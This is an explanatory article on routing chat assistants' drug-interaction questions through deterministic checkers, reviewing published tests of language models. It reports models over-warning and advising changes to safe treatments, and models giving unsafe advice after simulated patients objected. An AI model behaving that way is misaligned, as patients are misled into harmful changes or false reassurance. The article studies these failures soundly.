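# Should chat assistants route drug combination questions through deterministic interaction checkers?

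## What is an interaction checker, and what would it mean to route chat questions through one?

People who take more than one medicine often need to know whether they can safely combine them, and many now ask a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, which writes its answers with a large language model. Pharmacists have long used interaction checkers for the same question. A drug interaction is a change in the effect of one substance caused by taking another, and a checker is software that looks up a list of substances in a curated database and returns the recorded interactions, each with a severity grade. Checkers are deterministic, which means the same input and the same version of the database always give the same output. Language models, as companies usually run them, can give different answers to the same question. Some people therefore propose routing questions about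 drug combinations through a checker, which means sending them there before, or instead of, letting the model answer from its own knowledge.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (23 July 2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. In the United States, seven in ten of these conversations take place outside clinic hours, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), so a doctor is often unavailable.

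It is much less certain how many of these people ask about drug combinations. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev et al., 2026) sorted more than 500,000 Copilot health conversations from January 2026 by topic. Questions about symptoms and health concerns made up 10.9% of them, and 6.8% of those concerned medication safety, side effects and interactions. That is about 7 in every 1,000 health conversations. The same share of ChatGPT's audience would be about two million people a week, but this estimate treats a share of conversations as a share of people and assumes that people use ChatGPT and Copilot in the same way. It also includes questions about side effects and leaves out medication questions filed under other topics.

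Surveys give larger shares, because they ask what a person has ever done. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 22% of US adults said in June 2026 that they use chatbots for information about treatments. The only survey figure on interactions comes from the prescription-discount company SingleCare, which polled 1,000 US adults in March 2026. Of the 46% who had asked an AI tool about medication, 34% had checked interactions, which is roughly one in six of all adults polled. That figure may be unreliable, because 23% of the same group selected none of the listed purposes, even though they had just said they used AI for medication questions.

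### Two kinds of interaction

Some interactions, called pharmacokinetic, change how much of a drug is in the body. For example, the body breaks down simvastatin, a common cholesterol medicine, with an enzyme called CYP3A4, which the antibiotic clarithromycin blocks. Taking the two together raises total exposure to simvastatin (the area under the curve of blood concentration over time) about tenfold, according to *A population-based analysis of the risk of drug interaction*. That much simvastatin can damage muscle, and in the worst cases muscle tissue breaks down and the kidneys fail. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2011), therefore changed simvastatin's label from advice to avoid clarithromycin to a contraindication.

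Drug interactions can be fatal. Medsafe's *Simvastatin Interactions and Fatal Reports* (2014) describes 14 fatal reports involving simvastatin and drugs that interact with it, which New Zealand's monitoring centre received between 2000 and 2014. The reaction caused the death in seven cases, and simvastatin may have contributed in the other seven. Reports like these do not yield a rate, because nobody counted the people who took both drugs without harm. Most of the patients were 65 or older, and they had typically taken a short course of an antibiotic or antifungal while on long-term simvastatin. Someone given a new prescription in that situation might plausibly ask a chat assistant about the combination.

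In other interactions, called pharmacodynamic, the drugs' effects add up while the amount of each drug in the body stays the same. Opioids, which treat pain, and benzodiazepines, which treat anxiety and insomnia, both depress the central nervous system, and together they can slow breathing to the point of coma or death. The FDA (2016) put its strongest warning on both groups of drugs for this reason. It cited a North Carolina cohort in which patients who received both died of overdose at ten times the rate of those who received opioids alone (7.0 versus 0.7 deaths per 10,000 person-years). The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of that gap. The FDA also cited a study of US veterans in which a current benzodiazepine prescription was associated with 3.9 times the risk of fatal overdose.

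A checker has to handle these examples differently. The opioid warning covers whole classes of drugs as well as alcohol, while the advice for clarithromycin depends on the particular statin. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service in England advises that patients must stop simvastatin during the clarithromycin course, should take at most 20 mg of atorvastatin a day if they cannot avoid the combination, and can continue taking rosuvastatin.

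### Inside a checker

In a typical checker such as Lexicomp, which its publisher Wolters Kluwer now sells as Lexidrug, the user types at least two letters of a name and picks the right product from a menu. The list can include prescription and over-the-counter medicines, natural products, foods and alcohol. Software then has to convert each name to a standard code, a step known as name mapping, so that the brand name Zocor and the generic name simvastatin lead to the same entry. *A Minimum Representation of Potential Drug-Drug Interaction Knowledge and Evidence* (Banda, Beyan and colleagues, 2019) recommends public vocabularies for this, such as RxNorm or the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical classification. Lexidrug users identify each substance by choosing it from the menu, but a chat assistant has to work out the substances from free text.

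Next the software forms every possible pair. A list of *n* substances has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two drugs make one pair, five make ten, and ten make 45. The program looks up each pair and, where it finds a record, returns a risk rating and a link to a monograph, a short article with advice on managing the patient, a discussion of the literature and references. Lexidrug's ratings run from A to X:

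| Rating | Action | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | No known interaction | The data show no interaction between the two |
| B | No action needed | The drugs may interact, with little or no evidence of clinical concern |
| C | Monitor therapy | The benefits usually outweigh the risks, but someone should watch for harm; a minority of patients need a different dose |
| D | Consider therapy modification | A clinician must weigh benefit and risk for this patient and act: close monitoring, a new dose or another drug |
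| X | Avoid combination | The risks usually outweigh the benefits |

An interaction is actionable if it is serious enough that the treatment should be changed or the combination avoided. On this scale, all X interactions and most D interactions are actionable. Other publishers use different scales. Elsevier's help page *What are Drug Interaction Severity Ratings?* lists four levels, with "contraindicated" at the top, while Micromedex grades severity, speed of onset and quality of documentation separately, according to Merative's *MDX Drug Interactions Policy*. A program that switches databases therefore needs to reset its cut-off for the new scale.

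None of these grades is a probability of harm. *A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions* (Hochheiser, Jing and colleagues, 2021) lists ten items that a good record should contain, including the mechanism, the clinical consequences, the recommended action, the patient factors that change the risk, and how often people who take both drugs are harmed. That last item is rarely available. In Banda and colleagues' worked example, which covers the blood thinner warfarin taken with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, the consequences include bleeding in the gut and the brain, and the frequency of harm is listed as "Unknown".

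The grades are judgements by experts whom the publishers employ. More than 150 specialists, over 70 of them pharmacists, work on Wolters Kluwer's drug content, according to its *Drug information editorial excellence and integrity*. They start from product labels, clinical trials and treatment guidelines, and check journals and regulators daily for changes. Editors elsewhere also use case reports. Much of the work is deciding whether a study applies to ordinary patients. *Information needs for making clinical recommendations about potential drug-drug interactions* identifies 56 things that experts want to know, such as whether the participants were healthy volunteers and whether they took larger doses than doctors normally prescribe. Hochheiser and colleagues found that individual experts read and combine such evidence in their own ways, which is one reason two careful teams can grade the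 same pair differently.

### Where a language model's answer comes from

A language model on its own has no table of drug pairs. What it learned about clarithromycin and simvastatin is spread across numerical weights, which training adjusted over a very large body of text. The model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this sampling is why the same question to ChatGPT can produce different answers.

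Engineers can turn off the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable token, but answers from commercial services still vary. The largest cause, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), is that servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different sum. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is chosen, and so change the rest of the answer.

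LMSYS describes serving software that performs the arithmetic the same way regardless of batch size, so a company could run a model that always gives the same answer to identical text. But if one user writes "Zocor" and another writes "simvastatin", the model might still reach different conclusions, while a checker links both names to one record. A checker's answers can be repeatable and still wrong, because an error in a record affects everyone who looks it up.

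### Three designs

Suppose a man who takes simvastatin is prescribed clarithromycin for a chest infection and asks a chat assistant whether he can take both. A company could connect the assistant to a checker in three ways.

With an **optional lookup**, the model can query the checker but doesn't have to. If it answers from its weights instead, the checker does nothing for that user.

With a **required lookup**, the checker runs on every combination question, and its rating and monograph go into the model's input. The model then writes the reply and decides how much weight to give the result. It can ask about the dose or add that rosuvastatin would avoid the problem, but it can also play down a correct warning.

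With a **binding gate**, the checker's result determines what the assistant may say. If the checker rates the pair X, the assistant has to tell the man to avoid the combination, and the model controls at most the wording.

A gate also needs rules for what the assistant tells the user after the check. An "avoid combination" warning does not settle which drug to stop, and in 2011 the FDA told simvastatin patients not to stop their medicine unless a health professional told them to. The designers also have to decide what the assistant says when the checker finds no record, which can mean either that experts looked and found nothing or that nobody has looked. If the combination is in fact dangerous, telling the user that it is safe, or that nothing was found, is false reassurance.

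### Measuring the errors

Both a model and a checker can miss a dangerous combination or warn about a harmless one. The invented counts below describe 1,000 questions about drug combinations, of which 50 involve an actionable interaction and the rest involve harmless combinations.

| | Actionable | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning given | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| No warning | 5 | 760 | 765 |
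| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real (or actionable) interactions that the system flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless combinations that it leaves unflagged, here 760 of 950, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are correct, here 45 of 235, or 19%. About four in five warnings are therefore false alarms, despite the much higher sensitivity and specificity.

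The positive predictive value is low because few of the questions involve real danger. If 200 of the 1,000 questions involved an actionable interaction, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 180 correct warnings and 160 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 53%. A test on pairs that researchers chose so that half are dangerous will therefore overstate how often any system's warnings would be correct for ordinary users. The cut-off also matters, because a checker that warns from C upwards will catch more interactions, and raise more false alarms, than one that warns only at X.

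### The case for routing and the case against

Supporters of routing can argue that a checker's answers are repeatable. Two people who ask about the same pair on the same day get the same verdict, and a tester who has checked a record once knows what every later user will receive. The verdict is also traceable, because a pharmacist who doubts a rating can read the evidence cited in the monograph. Experts also keep the table up to date. For example, the simvastatin label allowed up to 10 mg a day with gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats, until June 2011, and has ruled out the combination since then. An editor can record that change in one place for all users, whereas a language model may have trained on years of text that gives both the old advice and the new. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can still make mistakes and encourages users to verify important information.

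Critics reply that the table is incomplete, and that competing databases often disagree about what to include. It also leaves out most context. The 2011 label allows up to 20 mg of simvastatin a day with the blood-pressure drug amlodipine, so 10 mg is within the limit and 40 mg is over it, but a lookup by drug name gives the same result for both. Some interactions are also deliberate. Doctors give low-dose ritonavir with certain HIV drugs because it slows the breakdown of those drugs. Lexidrug lists complicating factors such as kidney function, genetics and dosage form, which it calls dependencies, but a clinician has to apply them, and a person alone with a chat assistant may not know their own kidney function. Banda and colleagues consider this kind of information necessary for alerts that are both sensitive and specific. Without it, checkers tend to over-warn, and clinicians who see too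 many unimportant warnings develop alert fatigue, which means they respond less to all warnings, including important ones.

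## How often do language models misjudge a drug combination?

In 2023, pharmacists at Long Island University judged only 10 of 39 ChatGPT answers to real medication questions satisfactory. One of the unsatisfactory answers wrongly said that the Covid-19 drug Paxlovid does not interact with the blood-pressure medicine verapamil. More recent models rarely overlook a serious interaction when a tester lists the drugs and asks about them. Most now warn people to change treatments that are fine. How much a checker could help depends on whether a model misses interactions or gives unnecessary warnings, and on whether it is wrong about the drugs or about the patient.

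### Five models and three oral surgeons

The most detailed recent test, *Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons* (2025), used 500 simulated patients recovering from the removal of a difficult wisdom tooth. Each took a painkiller, the antibiotic amoxicillin with clavulanate and a short course of a steroid, along with long-term medicines such as blood thinners, statins or antidepressants. The Italian researchers gave each list once to each of five models and asked for a single Lexicomp grade from A to X. They counted only D and X as requiring action.

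Three oral surgeons, each with more than ten years of independent practice, supplied the reference answers. They graded all 500 cases separately, without seeing the models' output, and then met to settle disagreements by majority vote. They could consult Lexicomp, Micromedex and a third reference work, and they took the more serious grade when the sources differed. The models had no access to an interaction database.

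| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Same grade as the surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 42% | 33.8% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 98.0% | 56.7% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | about 56% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88% | 55% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 18% | 100% | 50.6% |

DeepSeek-Chat had the highest accuracy, 91.8%, but was probably the most dangerous of the five models. The accuracy figures imply that only 50 of the 500 cases required action, so a program that never warned would have been right 90% of the time. DeepSeek-Chat warned in nine cases, all correctly, and missed the other 41. ChatGPT-5 caught 49 of the 50, but it also warned in 195 of the 450 cases where the surgeons saw no need for action, so only a fifth of its warnings were correct. Its miss rate is also uncertain, because with only 50 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 11%.

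Most of ChatGPT-5's false warnings were fairly mild exaggerations. Its grade differed from the surgeons' by two or more steps in only nine cases (1.8%), so at least 186 of the 195 false warnings must have been cases that the surgeons graded C (monitor therapy) and ChatGPT-5 graded D (consider therapy modification). The surgeons still thought those patients should be monitored for harm. The test included few cases at either end of the scale, so it provides little evidence about combinations that nobody should take or drugs that do not interact at all.

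### What these rates would mean for 1,000 questions

In the surgeons' cases, one patient in ten needed a change of treatment. No one seems to have published an equivalent figure for people who ask a chat assistant about a drug combination. If we assume that 5% of such questions involve an actionable interaction, then 50 of every 1,000 people who ask are at risk.

ChatGPT-5 would correctly warn 49 of the 50 and miss one, given its sensitivity of 98.0%. It would also wrongly warn 43.3% of the other 950 people, about 411, because its specificity is 56.7%. Only 49 of its 460 warnings, about 11%, would be right. DeepSeek-Chat would correctly warn nine people, miss 41, and wrongly warn nobody.

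In general, if *p* is the share of questions that involve an actionable interaction, the positive predictive value is

sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

Other values of *p* give these rounded counts:

| Assumed actionable share | ChatGPT-5: correct warnings | ChatGPT-5: false warnings | Share of its warnings that are right | ChatGPT-5: misses | DeepSeek-Chat: misses |
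|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 429 | 2% | 0 | 8 |
| 5% | 49 | 411 | 11% | 1 | 41 |
| 10% | 98 | 390 | 20% | 2 | 82 |
| 20% | 196 | 346 | 36% | 4 | 164 |

People may be more likely to ask when they have a reason to worry, which would raise the true share. But even at 20%, ChatGPT-5 would give almost two false warnings for every correct one.

False warnings can do harm. Someone who stops a blood thinner because of one may have a stroke, and people who see many needless warnings may start to ignore them, as clinicians with alert fatigue do. Still, the 41 people whom DeepSeek-Chat would fail to warn are worse off, because it would falsely reassure them.

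A checker could supply most of the warnings that DeepSeek-Chat missed, provided the checker's table contained them. A checker that can only add warnings would barely help ChatGPT-5, because it could add at most one in this example, and nearly all of the benefit would have to come from removing false warnings. Letting the checker remove warnings is riskier, since an empty result can mean that nobody has studied the pair.

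All of this assumes that the models would be as accurate on chat questions as they were on the surgeons' cases. Nearly all of ChatGPT-5's false warnings in those cases were about combinations that needed monitoring. If most chat users ask about drugs that do not interact at all, its false alarm rate could be lower.

### Do other tests find the same pattern?

A test using real patients' medication lists gives some reason to doubt that hopeful interpretation. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 on the lists of 101 intensive-care patients in a Turkish hospital, who were on an average of eight drugs each. They asked it to report only interactions of grade D or X, and compared its alerts with those from the interaction checker in UpToDate, a reference service for clinicians that uses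 the same letter grades.

ChatGPT-5 raised 726 alerts. UpToDate graded 80 of those interactions (11%) D or X and another 297 B or C. It listed no interaction for the remaining 349, almost half the total. ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate graded D. Some of the 349 alerts may be more reasonable than this suggests, because the researchers did not count deliberate combinations, such as two blood-pressure drugs, as interactions when they used UpToDate.

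Longer drug lists make false alarms more likely. Eight drugs form 28 pairs, so a model that wrongly flags one pair in ten would raise about three false alarms for a typical patient in this study. A person who asks a chatbot about two drugs is asking about only one pair, so a false alarm is less likely.

The Turkish study's headline results, a sensitivity of 69.8% and a specificity of 52.4%, describe how well ChatGPT-5 and UpToDate agreed on D versus X among patients who had at least one such interaction, not how well ChatGPT-5 detected interactions. The patient counts are also hard to reconcile. The study reports that 84 of the 101 patients had a D or X interaction in UpToDate, but also that the median patient had none. The counts of individual alerts are easier to interpret.

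*Can large language models detect drug-drug interactions leading to adverse drug reactions?* (Achalme, Babin and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on reports drawn at random from France's national database of adverse drug reactions. An interaction was involved in 82 of the reports, and in 22 the patient had reacted badly to a drug without an interaction. ChatGPT detected 99% of the interactions, and Claude and Gemini each detected 95%. Depending on the model, they correctly ruled out an interaction in 8 to 15 of the 22 reports without one, a specificity of 36% to 68%. These reports were harder to judge than an ordinary question about a harmless combination, because every patient had become ill and an interaction was a plausible explanation. The models also did worse when the questions went beyond detection. Across all the questions about the interactions, ChatGPT answered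 66% correctly, Claude 68% and Gemini 33%.

The best result for a language model comes from anaesthesia. In *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, Lee, Simon and colleagues (2026) gave the free version of GPT-5 40 invented surgical cases and checked its answers against Lexicomp. They ran each case twice on the same day, from two new accounts. GPT-5 answered correctly in 39 cases the first time and 37 the second, or 76 of 80 (95%). Its four failures were partial. In one, it did not mention that the antidepressant fluoxetine affects how the body breaks down methadone.

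That 95% probably overstates how useful GPT-5 would be to someone who doesn't know whether there is a problem. Every case contained an interaction, and the prompt asked whether there were "any clinically relevant drug interactions or perioperative concerns", so a system that always reported a problem would do well. Without harmless cases, Lee and colleagues could not measure specificity. They also counted grade C interactions as significant, so the scoring did not penalize GPT-5 for treating a "monitor" pair as important. The same mistake hurt ChatGPT-5's results badly in the comparison with the surgeons.

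Older and smaller models miss dangerous pairs, especially in longer lists. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, hid one interacting pair in each of 250 lists of four to six drugs and asked three models to find it. GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and LLaMA3-70B picked the right pair in 69% to 80% of lists. When the pair was one that patients should avoid altogether, the models found it in 74% to 81% of lists. The task was easier than a real question in one respect, because every list contained an interaction.

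### Spotting the interaction and advising the patient

A model can also identify an interaction correctly and then give bad advice about it. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tried to distinguish this kind of error from errors caused by missing knowledge. They gave the coded health records of 277 adults in the north-west of England to gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025, and asked it to find medication problems and propose a remedy. Besides interactions, the task covered doses, missing blood tests and missing protective drugs. The model had no reference works to consult. An experienced clinician marked its output.

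The clinician found a problem in 206 of the 277 patients. The model flagged all 206 and correctly did not flag 59 of the other 71. But it both identified every problem and proposed the right remedy for only 71 of the 206. Its output was therefore fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), including the 59 it correctly did not flag.

The perfect detection rate is probably too high, because the clinician could see the model's output while judging each patient and may have been swayed towards agreeing with it. Normand and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by running the model ten times on each patient. The model's answers varied enough between runs that its agreement with the clinician should have been no higher than about 88%, but it was 96%.

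Of the model's 178 separate failures in 148 patients, only 25 were factual errors, and 153 came from applying knowledge badly. One patient was taking methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, with an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The model identified the interaction and recommended withholding the methotrexate. The clinician objected that this could bring back a serious condition, and that the right step was to ask the specialist. In another case, the model flagged that a contraceptive pill was less effective for a severely obese woman and advised stopping it before discussing an alternative, which would have left her without contraception until she had a replacement.

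A checker would not have prevented either of these errors. For the methotrexate patient, it would at best have returned a warning the model had already given. A good monograph might suggest closer monitoring instead of stopping treatment, but someone would still need to know why the patient was taking methotrexate and the earlier course of the illness.

Some of the 25 factual errors are better candidates for a checker. In five, the model was wrong about what a product contained. Monomil XL is a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, but the model treated it as containing the blood thinner clopidogrel in one case, as a calcium channel blocker in another and as an opioid in a third. Normand and colleagues suggest automatic lookups for errors like these, and a checker's name-mapping step would serve that purpose. In another 11, the model's thresholds contradicted UK guidelines, and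 an interaction table may not contain the correct ones. The model also repeatedly treated creams and other topical products as carrying the same risk as tablets. A lookup that uses only the drug's name would make the same mistake.

The study's finding that only one in seven errors was factual can't be assumed to hold for chatbot errors about interactions in general. The model in this study had years of records for each patient, whereas someone asking a chat assistant may give only two drug names. The instructions also required specific, decisive actions and ruled out vague referrals, which Normand and colleagues concede may have encouraged overconfidence. The consequences looked limited, with the reviewing clinician expecting no harm from 48.3% of the failures and mild harm from 43.5%. However, one failure, a recommendation to stop the heart drug verapamil immediately, could have caused severe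 harm.

A separate test suggests that models often make poor use of information about the patient. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,001 scenarios that each pair a prescription with a profile of 20 facts about the patient. A 400 mg dose of ibuprofen, for instance, is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who has poor kidney function or takes warfarin. Removing the profile hardly changed the accuracy of models without special training.

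Even with the profile, Llama-3.3-70B flagged 33% of safe prescriptions and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B flagged 65%. About half of the safe cases were deliberate near-misses, so the rates for ordinary prescriptions might be lower. Before extra training, Qwen3-14B caught 83% of unsafe prescriptions and flagged 15% of safe ones. After learning to go through the patient's details before giving a verdict, it caught 96% and flagged 7%, on drugs that were absent from its training cases. Companies may therefore be able to reduce this kind of error by changing the model, without any lookup. But the models in this test were much smaller than the ones behind the main chat assistants, so the size of the improvement may not carry over.

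Models can also fail to mention an interaction that the user did not ask about. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) includes two such conversations about the antidepressant escitalopram. The model did not warn about dextromethorphan, a common ingredient in cough medicines, in one conversation, or about the herbal remedy St John's wort in the other. Either can combine with escitalopram to cause serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin activity. In a third conversation, the model told a patient who sometimes took clonazepam to ask a neurologist about interactions with a new epilepsy drug, but did not explain that the two drugs together could depress the nervous system. These examples don't show how often models make such mistakes. They matter for routing because a system that runs the checker only when someone asks about a combination would not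 have run it in conversations like the first two.

### Who decides what the right answer is?

All of these error rates depend on reference answers, which experts disagree about. *Drug-drug interaction identification* and the anaesthesia study both took their severity grades from Lexicomp or its successor. *Potential drug-drug interaction risks of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in outpatients* compared Lexicomp's interaction tool with Micromedex and found that they agreed on the severity of only 5 of the 32 pairs both listed. The same model could therefore look overcautious when graded against one database and accurate when graded against the other.

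These studies are also limited as evidence for routing, because if Lexicomp supplies the right answers, its own checker scores 100% by construction. Blotske and colleagues write that such software has "perfect performance" on the interactions in its database, which is true but does not show that its grades are good advice. These tests measure how often a model disagrees with a checker. To find out which serves patients better, researchers would need to grade both against an independent standard, such as a panel of specialists or records of actual harm. The French reports come closest, but they exclude the many people who took a risky combination and were fine.

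*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that its synthetic cases do not capture uncertainty, patients' preferences or the judgement that goes into real prescribing. The testers in the studies above also supplied clean lists of drug names, so the models never had to work out what someone meant by "my water pill". Most testers asked each question only once or twice, in one fixed wording, so their results provide little evidence about how models respond when a user phrases it differently.

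Finally, the models keep changing. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 records of medical research on language models. By the second quarter of 2026, the newest model named in a study was on average about 18 months old at publication, up from about four months in early 2023. The interaction studies show a similar delay. For example, Ceylan and colleagues published in September 2026 but had collected ChatGPT-5's answers a year earlier.

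Older results show how much the balance between missed interactions and false alarms can shift. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation of ChatGPT-3.5 on hospital patients that found a sensitivity of only 6% to 16% and a specificity above 95%. This pattern is much closer to DeepSeek-Chat's than to ChatGPT-5's. They also cite a 2023 test in which ChatGPT identified 39 of 40 common interactions, so part of the difference must come from the choice of questions. If a company built its routing rules around one model's errors, its next model could make the opposite kind.

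There appears to be no published interaction test of any model released in the second half of 2026. The closest recent work, *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management* (Durmuş and Bulun Yediyıldız, 2026), evaluated GPT-5.4 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models on 100 cases about managing blood thinners around surgery. That task is related to interaction checking but not the same, and the prompts included the relevant guideline, so the models did not have to rely on memory. Current assistants may well make fewer errors than ChatGPT-5 did in October 2025. The most important number for routing is their false alarm rate on ordinary questions from the public, which nobody seems to have measured even for the older models.

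## Does a model give the same answer when the same question is put differently?

People ask about the same two drugs in many ways. Some send identical text twice. Others reword the question or write the brand name Zocor instead of simvastatin. Sometimes the two drugs appear partway through a long text, such as a discharge letter. Some users object to the first answer, which can make the model change it.

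Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token, helps only when the text is identical. In the other three situations the model receives different text, which changes the probability of every possible next token, so the most probable answer can change too.

### Sending the same text twice

The way a server batches requests can change a model's answer even when the text is identical and the temperature is zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that batching has little effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, and the most effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model should therefore repeat a warning it is nearly certain to give, but a borderline warning may appear in one run and not in another.

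Public chat assistants at their ordinary settings give fairly stable answers when asked the same question again. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, gave five assistants the same 100 prescriptions twice, 24 hours apart. The intraclass correlation between the two rounds, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.82 to 0.95. Doubao and Qwen were the least consistent, and drug interactions were among their least stable topics.

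Other tests found more variation. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* compared answers given two weeks apart. The accuracy rating stayed the same for only 67% of them, and the safety rating for 83%. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* reports good reproducibility but cites an earlier study in which only 3 of 12 answers stayed the same.

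### The same drugs under other names

*TABIB*, a French benchmark (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026), is the most direct test of the other situations. It uses 68 drug pairs from the French regulator's interaction list, 18 of them contraindicated and 50 advised against. Seven open models had to assign each pair one of the regulator's four severity grades, or "none". The models have 2 to 9 billion parameters (numerical weights), so they fit on a single workstation and are far smaller than the models behind the main chat assistants. All the results below are at temperature zero.

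| Model | Correct grade, generic names | Correct grade, brand names | Pairs whose grade changed with the names | Change in sensitivity inside a clinical note | Conversations with unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 E2B | 72% | 60% | 34% | −74 points | 0% |
| Gemma4 E4B | 60% | 22% | 56% | −26 points | 12% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 21% | 21% | 32% | −35 points | 21% |
| Ministral-3 8B | 18% | 9% | 41% | 0 points | 28% |
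| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 15% | 19% | 52% | −26 points | 0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano 4B | 9% | 4% | 50% | +85 points | 22% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 9% | 0% | 44% | −16 points | 16% |

Gemma4 E4B was 38 percentage points less accurate when questions used brand names instead of generic names. Qwen3.5 9B was equally accurate with both, but it changed its grade for a third of the drug pairs. It corrected as many grades as it got newly wrong, so a test that reports only accuracy would miss these changes.

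Even with generic names, five of the seven models did no better than about chance on questions with five options. Some of their changed answers are therefore probably noise. The two Gemma models did better with generic names, so their results are more informative. Some changes were also less serious than they look, because a switch from "contraindicated" to "advised against" still warns the user.

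Temperature made little difference. At the temperatures the models' makers recommend, the share of changed grades ranged from 37% to 74%, compared with 32% to 56% at a temperature of zero. Switching the question from French to English also changed many answers, although generic drug names are nearly identical in the two languages. Ministral-3 gave the same grade in both languages for 84% of drug pairs, and Nemotron did so for 7%.

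Larger models are sensitive to drug names too, at least on exam questions. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, built a dataset called RABBITS by replacing generic names with brand names in two sets of medical exam questions. Accuracy fell by 4% on average. The larger open models were more accurate with the original names but also more sensitive to the swap. Llama-3-70B, for example, dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. The commercial models generally lost less. The larger models lost accuracy on the exam questions even though they matched brand names to generic names correctly more than 97% of the time when asked directly.

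One likely reason is that generic names are more common than brand names in the training text that Gallifant and colleagues searched. Another is that generic names of drugs in the same class often share an ending, such as "-cillin" for penicillin-type antibiotics. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, attached real endings to invented stems and found that models often treated the results, such as "dimicillin", as real medicines of that class. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) summarizes their results for Olmo 3, a small open model. For 12–18% of real drugs, the model's answers depended mainly on the ending. For another 51–59%, its answers barely differed from those it gave about made-up names. The rarer a drug was in the training text, the more the model relied on the ending.

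The ending of a generic name, such as "-statin", can indicate a drug's class, but a brand name like Zocor (simvastatin) lacks that clue. The ending can also mislead, because drugs of one class do not always interact in the same way. For example, a patient starting clarithromycin must stop simvastatin but can continue rosuvastatin.

### The same pair inside a longer text

Touchent and de la Clergerie also placed each pair in a clinical note of about 120 words and asked the same question. Nothing in the notes suggested that anyone had already ruled out an interaction. Gemma4 E2B's sensitivity fell by 74 points.

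The results for harmless pairs suggest that Gemma4 E2B stopped giving most of its warnings inside the notes, both correct and incorrect, rather than simply overlooking the drugs. The test included 68 pairs with no listed interaction. The model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose by 7 points inside the notes even though its sensitivity fell by 73.5 points, so its specificity must have risen by 2 × 7 + 73.5 = 87.5 points. The model must therefore have flagged at least 87.5% of the harmless pairs when the question stood alone.

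Nemotron flagged almost no interactions when asked directly, but flagged them systematically inside a note. Ministral-3's answers were perfectly stable, but only because it reported an interaction nearly every time, even for harmless pairs.

TABIB does not establish why the notes had this effect. One plausible explanation is that a model that lacks information about the pair relies on the wording, and a short question about two drugs may suggest a problem while a clinical note reads like routine care. If larger models do the same, ChatGPT-5, which gave false alarms in the oral surgeons' cases, could instead miss interactions when a user pastes in a long letter. No published study appears to have tested how brand names or clinical notes affect answers to interaction questions like TABIB's from the models that now run the main chat assistants.

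### When the user objects

In TABIB's conversation test, a simulated patient raised ten objections to the model's first answer. Each model had 100 of these conversations, and the share that ended in unsafe advice ranged from 0% to 28% across models. The highest rate, Ministral-3's, overstates the risk with ordinary patients because one of the five styles of objection was less realistic than the others. Ministral-3 gave unsafe advice in 60% of the conversations using that style, compared with 20% for the other four.

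MedGemma scored 0% because it never gave unsafe advice, but 61% of its replies avoided taking a position, for example by telling the patient to see a doctor without repeating the danger. These results are rough, because two of the small models judged the replies, their agreement ranged from fair to good depending on the model they were judging, and no clinician checked the labels.

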